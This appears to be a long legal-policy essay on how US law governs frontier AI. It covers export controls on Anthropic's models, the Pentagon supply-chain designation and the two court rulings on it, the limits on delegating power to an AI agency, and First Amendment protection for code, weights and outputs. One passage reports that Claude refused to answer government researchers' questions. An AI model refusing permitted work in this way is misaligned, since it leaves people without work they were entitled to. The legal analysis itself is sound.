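Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use it.

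There is a respectable case for the order. Congress wrote the 2018 section for technologies too new to be on existing control lists, and the department included AI when it first asked the public which technologies the section should cover. The section also expressly mentions telling a particular person that an export needs a license. An AI model that can break into well-defended computers would be useful to a hostile intelligence service, and officials who learn of a jailbreak cannot wait a year for public comments on a rule.

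The main objection is that using a model is not the same as exporting it. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export only if the technology is "released", meaning the person can inspect it or learn what it contains. Someone who asks Claude a question gets an answer but never sees the weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that, according to the Commerce Department's export bureau, potential access alone is not a release. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion from transfers of sensitive technology to "the mere usage" of AI models.

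Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a way around this problem. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something the export rules cover, such as a weapon component. The company plainly releases that answer to the user. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter imposed the license requirement on the models themselves and did not mention answers or specify any controlled items. Rozenshtein's theory could support a narrow order about dangerous answers more easily than one that also blocked harmless uses, such as a foreign student asking Claude to correct her grammar.

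The department may also have skipped an interagency review. The 2018 section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through such a review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). His position is easier to defend under the military intelligence regulation, which lets the bureau act by notice to one company. But that regulation concerns particular countries and users, and the order covered every foreign national in the world.

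The major questions doctrine would have fit the case awkwardly. The letter concerned one company, and the statute exists to control exports for national security, but the letter's logic would let the department decide who may use any frontier model, which looks much like the licensing power that Congress has declined to create. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, raised the wider consequences in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). *Loper Bright* would have helped Anthropic more, because the government had never before applied this reading of "export" to AI models, so the reading has no history to give it weight.

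Anthropic would still have had trouble getting a court to hear these arguments. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the usual statute for challenging agencies, so a company has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. Requiring a license to share a model may also limit speech, which would support a First Amendment claim. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that outsiders could not check the government's reasoning because it had not published the order. Once Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic had little left to sue over, and officials could use the same legal theory again.

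### A request instead of an order

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model only to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned a launch open to everyone. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release.

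The government did not cite a statute for this delay because it did not issue an order. OpenAI could in theory have refused. But it had just seen its competitor Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The liberal think tank infers this from the timing. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns about releasing the model, and a company that agrees to a delay cannot easily argue in court that officials forced it to.

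### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had already been fighting the government for months over a different matter. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 and wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance.

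According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026, that it had three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

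Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defense. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in the federal trial court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

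Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts, including as a subcontractor, but neither allows officials to take a model off the market. Exclusion can still put heavy pressure on a company, because contractors may stop using its products altogether rather than only in their military work. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

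The Pentagon's best argument is that it must be able to rely on its suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the designation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects that commanders face uncertainty when the maker of a crucial system reserves control over lawful military uses. But Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could choose not to buy from such a supplier (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

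### Two courts, two statutes

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The memo's main claim was that Anthropic might have secret access to the models after delivering them. Anthropic showed that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government later backed away from the claim.

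Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, complained in it of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract and said they were "very close". Lin also held that Hegseth had no statutory authority to order contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

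The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate what the government buys. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that under this broader wording the majority did not require hostile intent, only that Anthropic's training of the model could constrain military operations. The majority also decided that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. It accepted that he had skipped procedures the statute requires but called the error harmless.

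| | San Francisco case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Latest reported position | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The difference in wording explains much of the disagreement, but the judges also interpreted the same events differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions. Lin had discounted it because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought Anthropic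 could influence the model through updates. But Lin had found that a new version was a separately trained model that the Pentagon would test before using.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority said it should resolve ambiguities in the statute in the government's favor because national security was involved. That is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find the best reading themselves. If other courts take the same approach, the rulings that limit agencies will restrain them least on national security, where officials are most likely to claim power over frontier models. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute also required malicious intent.

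Both cases may continue. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. In the San Francisco case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and Axios (2026), in *Judge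 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected it to appeal her final ruling too.

The two disputes also pushed Anthropic in opposite directions. The Pentagon penalized it for restricting how the government could use Claude, while the Commerce Department cut off its models because they might let other people do too much. Each department may have had its reasons, but a developer could not have learned from any published rule what the government wanted.

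### Is no statute worse than a licensing statute?

Londoño argues that informal control may be worse than a formal licensing agency, which would at least have to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. His main evidence is the Fable affair, in which Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House and the industry had no reason to expect export controls. He calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and wants Congress to replace it with a statute.

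He goes too far in saying that nobody has any recourse, since Lin had already blocked one of the Pentagon's designations within a month. But the company could sue in that case because Hegseth had issued formal orders and, by statute, had to justify them in writing. A request like the one to OpenAI leaves a judge with much less to review, so an official who wants to avoid the courts has a reason to ask rather than order, and to leave the threat of an order implicit.

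The Center for American Progress makes a similar criticism from the left. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it worries that the president can decide in secret who gets a new model and when. He could give the Republican Party early access before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a model that competes with one his family has invested in. In its view, the steps taken so far together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one. The major questions doctrine offers little protection against this because a court looks at the order in front of it, and each of these steps was small.

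The administration can reply that Congress had years to act and did not, and that the administration's improvised methods were fast. Fable was back in less than three weeks with stronger safeguards. That is a good reason to give officials some emergency power, but Congress could grant a power that works just as quickly and requires officials to explain their decisions. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

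Cato and the Center for American Progress would probably write different statutes. Londoño wants one limited to significant risks, with room for the industry to lead. The Center wants a fuller framework that includes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the president's decision. The Center would apply those safeguards whichever law the president used, so that he could not avoid them by going back to export controls. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to address the same problem.

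## How much power may Congress hand to an AI agency?

A statute written for frontier AI would answer the main complaint against the executive's improvised controls, that Congress never authorized them. Other legal objections would remain, because Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists and can delegate them to an agency, a president or a private auditor only within limits.

### The power to regulate training

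The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has usually read that power broadly. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) concerned two Californians who used homegrown marijuana for medical reasons, as state law allowed. They sold nothing, and their marijuana never left the state. The Court still held, six to three, that Congress could ban this, because homegrown marijuana as a whole could affect the national market.

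Training a frontier model is a much easier case because the developer buys chips from other states and countries, rents data centers and sells access to the model nationwide. *Raich* also helps the government in a harder case, where someone only keeps a downloaded copy of a dangerous model's weights. Taken together, such copies could defeat a national permit system even if nobody sold them.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed that the commerce power did not allow Congress to make people buy health insurance, because Congress can regulate existing commerce but cannot force people to take part in it. The Court upheld the requirement as a tax. A testing rule for developers stays within this limit on the commerce power, since they have already chosen to build and sell models. A law ordering a company outside the industry to start training models would be much harder to defend.

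Opponents of state AI laws have little reason to dispute this. Kevin Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that frontier development belongs exclusively to the federal government, partly because a laboratory cannot afford a separate training run for each state's rules. He would leave the states to regulate how people use AI. Someone who accepts his argument may still think federal licensing is unwise, but can hardly claim that Congress lacks the power.

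### How much guidance an agency needs

The nondelegation doctrine is based on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Congress may let an agency work out the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court explained that Congress must make clear the general policy the agency should pursue and the boundaries of its authority. An agency whose decisions affect the whole economy needs more guidance than one that settles a narrow technical question.

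The test is easy to pass. A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down under it, both in 1935. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a sex-offender registration law that let the attorney general decide how it applied to people convicted before it passed. But four justices showed interest in a stricter test, which raised hopes that the doctrine would be revived. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and may leave others only to fill in details or find facts.

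The Supreme Court disappointed those hopes in *Consumers' Research*, upholding the FCC's subsidy program by six votes to three. The statute required the FCC to collect enough money from telephone companies to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The challengers said Congress had to set a maximum amount or a rate. Justice Kagan replied that a law letting the FCC raise up to $5 trillion would pass their test and still leave the agency with boundless power. She said Congress had limited the agency more effectively by specifying whom the program should help and which services qualified.

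Her example is relevant to AI bills because so many of them depend on a numerical threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations determines which models a law covers, but guidance on what the agency should require of them has to come from the rest of the text.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would require its new agency to mitigate the "major security risks" of advanced general-purpose AI. That is a clear policy, and the bill sets some limits by listing the permits the agency may require and the matters its panels must consider. The courts have accepted vaguer instructions. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". Nuclear power is an even closer precedent, since Congress let a commission license reactors with few instructions beyond protecting health, safety and national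 security.

The bill's weakest point is its failure to specify how much risk is acceptable. The air-pollution law required standards that were strict enough but no stricter than necessary, and the FCC could not collect more than its programs needed. The model bill sets no comparable limit and would let the agency define the "extremely high concern" tier, which might amount to a ban. Under Gorsuch's test, that tier would be at serious risk of being struck down, because deciding which systems nobody may deploy is a major policy choice. Under the present test it would probably survive, though defining it in the statute would improve its chances.

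Congress can let such a definition change over time. The FCC's statute called universal service an "evolving level" of service, and the Supreme Court accepted this, since a law that guaranteed every home a landline would have become obsolete. The FCC could fund new services only if they met the same criteria as the old ones. An AI agency could likewise revise a compute threshold each year if the statute specified the danger the threshold was meant to track.

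### The model bill's disputed clauses

Neil Chilson complains that the bill's rulemaking section bypasses Congress and the courts, and Zvi Mowshowitz partly agreed on thezvi. The complaint covers several clauses, and for several of them, whether the clause is a bad idea and whether a court would refuse to apply it have different answers.

The 60-day wait that the agency could skip comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996 and gives Congress time to cancel a major rule. To cancel one, Congress must pass a resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but which the president can veto. The act already lets the president skip the wait for an emergency or for national security. The model bill would give a similar power to the agency's head, who would have to find that avoiding the delay was necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk.

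Mowshowitz, who accepted the clause, thought a company could challenge the finding in court. He is probably wrong, since the 1996 act bars judges from reviewing determinations made under it, though a company could still sue over the rule itself. A court would almost certainly uphold the clause, because Congress created the waiting period and can shorten it.

The 20 percent clause is harder to defend. The 1996 act forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in "substantially the same" form, but the bill would let the AI agency get around that with a 20 percent change. Suppose Congress cancelled a rule that set a threshold at 10^25 operations. The agency could reissue it with a threshold of 8 × 10^24, which would cover more models. Congress would then have to pass another resolution, which the president who appointed the agency's head could veto.

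Mowshowitz wanted to delete the clause and suggested that an agency instead tell Congress when a new rule might resemble a cancelled one, so that Congress could send it back or change its mind. Judges would probably not undo the clause's effect, because one Congress can amend what an earlier one enacted, and the bar on judicial review would discourage a court from comparing the new rule with the cancelled one. Legislators who share Chilson's objection should therefore remove the clause before they vote.

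The bill also has a paragraph headed "Major Questions Doctrine", which says that Congress means to delegate authority over these risks and that courts should interpret the act broadly. Mowshowitz admitted that the language should make readers uncomfortable, but he defended it by arguing that Congress could not keep up if it had to pass a new law every time the technology changed.

This paragraph would achieve less than either man assumed. The doctrine requires clear authority for an extraordinary power, and the sections that create the permits already provide it. If the agency claimed a power the bill does not describe, such as setting the prices of AI services, the paragraph would not help, because it covers only "the methods described in this Act". The instruction to read the act broadly could even backfire, because an agency that took it literally would strengthen its opponents' nondelegation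 argument. Courts prefer a narrow reading of a statute if a broad one would make it unconstitutional, and in *Consumers' Research* the majority criticized the challengers for reading the law "extravagantly" in order to create a constitutional problem.

A court would also need "clear and convincing evidence" that a stricter rule was unnecessary for security or beyond the agency's authority before setting it aside. Mowshowitz's first instinct was that a judge would laugh at this standard. He consulted Google's chatbot Gemini, whose answer was that courts would respect it.

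Congress has wide power to tell courts how closely to review an agency's work, so a judge would probably follow the clause on disputed facts about risk. But standards of evidence apply to facts, and whether the agency exceeded its authority is mostly a question of law, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*. Judges would also be very reluctant to read the clause as blocking a constitutional claim. The clause would mainly weaken the ordinary rule that a court can strike down a regulation because the agency gave bad reasons for it. A poorly reasoned regulation might stand because nobody could prove that removing it was safe.

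The bill's severability clause drew the angriest reaction. Such clauses usually provide that if a court finds one part of a law unconstitutional, the rest stays in force. This one states that even a short interruption in enforcement "could allow for catastrophic harm". It would have courts keep the remaining provisions unless that would be counterproductive for reducing major security risks, and "amend" an invalid part so that it reduces risk as far as the Constitution permits. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, said the clause almost literally claimed that AI was "too scary to follow the constitution".

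Mowshowitz also disliked the clause at first, but decided it was good law that needed slight rewording. He pointed out that it directs courts to obey the Constitution, and that it would preserve less of the law than a standard clause if the remaining provisions did more harm than good. To illustrate how a court might amend a law, he imagined the Supreme Court ruling in the health insurance case that the insurance requirement was not a tax, then changing it into one because Congress had given permission.

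That example shows why the last part would fail. Chief Justice Roberts upheld the requirement because he could fairly read the existing words as a tax, without adding new ones. Judges can choose among possible readings of a statute, strike out a phrase or refuse to apply it to certain people, but they do not draft replacements. A law calling for them to do so would itself hand legislative power to another branch. A court would probably cut the invalid provision, keep whatever could work without it and ignore the invitation to amend. Mittelsteadt was right that the wording was provocative, but it would not have protected the act from being struck down.

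### Who controls the agency's head?

Congress used to be able to keep regulators at some distance from the president by creating a commission with members from both parties and letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

The Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members without claiming any misconduct, and the Court held that he could. It treated the FTC's main tasks (writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in federal court) as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. An AI agency that wrote safety rules and granted permits would exercise the same kind of power, so Congress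 probably could not protect its head from being fired.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The same day, the Court refused to let Trump fire a Fed governor, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The justices link the exception to the early national banks, which influenced monetary policy without full presidential control, and a new AI agency would have no similar precedent.

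*Slaughter* does not invalidate any of the leading bills. The Romney bill, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act all give their powers to departments whose secretaries the president can already dismiss. But the ruling removes the most obvious reply to critics who fear that a president would use an AI agency against companies he disliked. It also weakens some of the model bill's safeguards. Jules Robins, in comments to Mowshowitz, praised a provision that let a second official legally challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. The president might now be able to fire that official as well. Randomly chosen permit panels would also protect companies less if the president could remove the panel members, a question the Court left open.

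Gorsuch joined the majority but warned that a president who controls every agency can combine their powers. A company that survives an FCC investigation might then face a new FTC rule or a penalty from the workplace safety agency. He also warned that Congress can give away a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto the bill that takes it back. An AI statute that expired after a few years unless Congress renewed it would avoid that problem, because the power would end without a bill for the president to veto.

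Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority of votes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. If a five-member commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to act against a company, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. The president could fire the other party's members, but the remaining three could not reach four votes.

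The research service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. A deadlocked AI commission would block every new model if each one needed a license, and would block none, even the dangerous ones, if the commission only had a veto. Congress could require the extra votes only for orders against a single company and let the president's appointees handle routine approvals.

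### Fines and the right to a jury

Agencies often prefer to impose fines themselves, before their own judges, because it is quicker than going to court. The Supreme Court restricted this practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an internal proceeding to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

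A fine for lying to an AI agency about test results would closely resemble the securities fraud penalty in *Jarkesy*. A fine for failing to register a training run is a less clear case, because no such duty existed at common law. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let the government fine employers without a jury trial for breaking new workplace safety rules. The Court in *Jarkesy* read that decision narrowly but did not overrule it. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* suggests that he would like to move more such cases to the courts.

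A careful drafter would let the agency investigate and then sue in federal court, where the company could ask for a jury. This would take longer, and a penalty of $1 million a day would deter a developer less if it were imposed three years later. But *Jarkesy* has little effect on the powers that critics fear most. Officials could still refuse a permit or suspend a model without a jury, because neither action is a fine. The model bill's prison sentences would already require a criminal trial.

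### Private auditors

Several bills rely on private auditors because the government lacks enough specialists. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", since the producers had interests opposed to those of the companies they would govern. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them.

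The Supreme Court confirmed the distinction in *Consumers' Research*. A private company estimates how much money the FCC's subsidy programs need, and the challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court answered that it does not matter how often the commission approves the figures, as long as they have no effect until it does.

Appeals courts have disagreed about how much government supervision a private regulator needs. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the FTC could not change the rules. After Congress gave the FTC that power, the court accepted the rulemaking, but in 2024 it objected to the authority's enforcement powers. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld those powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider in light of *Consumers'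 Research*. In a separate 2024 case, the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the decision.

The FINRA case is the best guide for AI. An auditor who checks a developer's safeguards and reports to officials is only giving advice, but one whose refusal keeps a model off the market is closer to governing, particularly if the developer cannot appeal. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would require an auditor's certificate before deployment, so it would be safer from constitutional challenge if a developer could ask the federal office to overrule a refusal. The auditors should also have no stake in a competing laboratory. Private accountants have audited public companies under federal law since the 1930s, so requiring an outside audit is not in itself a constitutional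 problem.

### Can lawful rulemaking keep up?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a well-drafted licensing law could survive in court. They expect slow rulemaking to be its largest obstacle. AI developers may replace their leading models more than once during the public comment period and the lawsuits that follow.

Even the 2024 model bill, which tries to speed up rulemaking, allows 30 months to set deployment conditions for its most dangerous tier. Mark and Scher also point out that governments tend to act after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that a country could recover in the same way from a misaligned system more capable than people.

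Agencies can already skip the comment period for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. Some statutes also allow emergency rules, but courts can still block them if they think the agency lacks the power to issue them. In November 2021 the workplace safety agency used such a provision to require vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule two months later.

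The clauses that Chilson attacked are largely an attempt to avoid the delays of normal rulemaking, so removing all of them would slow the agency down. Congress could get much of the same speed in less objectionable ways. It could write the first thresholds and tests into the statute, so that the agency could enforce them from the first day. It could also let an urgent rule take effect at once but expire after six months unless the agency had completed the normal procedure. Orders about a single model do not need rulemaking, so delay is a smaller problem for emergency suspensions than for general safety standards.

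## Does the First Amendment protect training and releasing a model?

An AI statute with clear limits and fast procedures would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. How far the amendment restricts Congress depends on which part of a developer's work a rule covers. A rule might cover publishing research papers, writing source code, training a model, storing or publishing its weights, or selling access to its outputs. The case for protection is strongest for papers and source code and weakest for training runs and weights. Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of a language model is speech, so predictions rest mostly on lower-court rulings about older programs.

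### Source code

The main precedents come from a 1990s dispute over encryption. The government wanted to stop foreign armies and terrorists from hiding their messages, so it required a license to export encryption software. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the program and even the academic paper describing it, though it later dropped its claim about the paper. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code is different because it can also control a computer. Fletcher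 replied that "one drop" of function could not remove the protection, and pointed out that the Supreme Court had not begun its draft-card burning case by asking whether the fire served a practical purpose, such as keeping the protester warm.

Snuffle was an unusually easy case because the code filled fewer than four printed pages, lacked a component it needed to encrypt anything and was partly a protest against the export rules. The opinion is also weaker authority than its fame suggests. The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew it less than five months later so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The 1997 trial-court decision in Bernstein's favor remains, and the Free Speech Center's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls it the leading case on encryption and free speech,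 but it does not bind other courts.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code but required a license to export the same code electronically. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it, and that the government must show harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test, because the government had just changed them.

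A year later, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) showed the limits of this protection. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected films on DVD, and the studios sued him. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did to DVDs and not any idea it expressed.

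The code that trains a model is quite similar to Snuffle. Engineers write it in readable languages such as Python, discuss it with one another and learn many of the techniques in graduate courses. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect it, though perhaps less fully when it is a company's private property. A ban on publishing the code would be hard to defend, but a ban on running it on a hundred thousand chips would still leave everyone free to read and discuss it.

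### Training runs

Critics of regulation have good arguments that the First Amendment protects training a model, even though running code in a data center looks more like manufacturing than speaking. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating information is speech, and it struck down a Vermont law that kept drug marketers from using pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribed. A trained model is arguably information that the developer has created.

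The second argument is that the government may not single out the raw materials of expression. In 1983 the Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption for small publishers left only a few large newspapers paying it. A training rule with a compute threshold would likewise fall on a few large companies and restrict the chips they need to build a product that generates language.

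A court would ask why the law singles those companies out, though. Minnesota treated newspapers differently, but an ordinary sales tax could have served any purpose it had for doing so. Congress could answer that the largest training runs produce the models most capable of breaking into computers. The Court has also allowed general rules to burden speakers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it allowed New York to close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. A limit on training would probably survive unless officials applied it based on the opinions they expected a model to express.

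### Weights

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. Nobody discusses a trillion numbers one by one, and even specialists mostly cannot say what particular numbers do. Weights determine how a machine responds to an input, so they resemble object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer executes directly. The *Bernstein* judges said in a footnote that they expressed no view on object code because Snuffle did not involve any, so Mark and Scher are wrong to say that the panel refused to protect it. Their prediction therefore depends more on the comparison with object code than on precedent.

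Post's *Encryption Source Code* (2000) describes a test that Lee Tien, one of Bernstein's lawyers, had proposed. Under it, the First Amendment presumptively covers a communication if the speaker intends "to produce understanding in a hearer" through the conventional meaning of the words. A developer who uploads weights mostly intends other people to run them, so the presumption may not cover the upload.

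*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller urged them to follow its signals without using their own judgment. The Second Circuit declined to treat the program as protected speech and upheld a requirement that the seller register as a trading adviser. Unlike a chatbot that explains the causes of the First World War, an AI agent that attacks a network on instruction, without anyone reading what it writes along the way, is similar to that program.

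The best argument for protecting weights is that a medium can carry speech even if nobody can read it, as with the grooves of a record. In 2011 the Supreme Court gave full protection to video games, which stores sell as object code. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architect's plans combine expressive design with structural details that the government can regulate. They admit that the comparison works less well for a language model, because the model's function is to produce expression. If the government bans the weights, it also stops people from using them to write essays and translations.

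That argument is strongest for an open-weight developer who publishes a model so that others can study and build on it. But a model's weights contain no particular message, unlike a record, which contains a song that a musician chose to record. A court could accept the argument and still follow *Corley* in upholding a rule directed at what the weights enable a computer to do.

### What a model writes

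A person who uses a chatbot to draft a political leaflet is speaking, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the leaflet. The Cato Institute (2024) emphasizes how useful such tools are to speakers and readers. Politicians and activists can use AI to translate their messages for new audiences, and in September 2023 about a third of generative AI users were using it to learn about a topic.

Judges have already protected expression that people made with AI. The maker of a parody that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice sued over a California law against deceptive election videos, and in 2024 a federal judge in the state blocked most of the law.

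A chatbot's answer is harder to attribute to a speaker if the user only asked a question and the developer did not foresee the reply. One argument for protecting it could rely on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda, even though the foreign authors may have had no constitutional rights of their own. Mark and Scher object that having a listener does not make a sound speech, since a tree is not speaking when people hear it fall. They think courts will protect outputs as the speech of people using a tool and will not give the model rights of its own. Corporations have speech rights partly because they are associations of people, which a model is not.

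The best-known ruling on chatbot output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the company had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She accepted, however, that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

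Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* called the speech rights of AI companies "legally ambiguous" in 2025 and expressed hope that *Garcia* and a similar suit against OpenAI would clarify them. But the parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's ruling. Under that ruling, a developer with a better explanation could still win.

### How strictly a court would judge the rules

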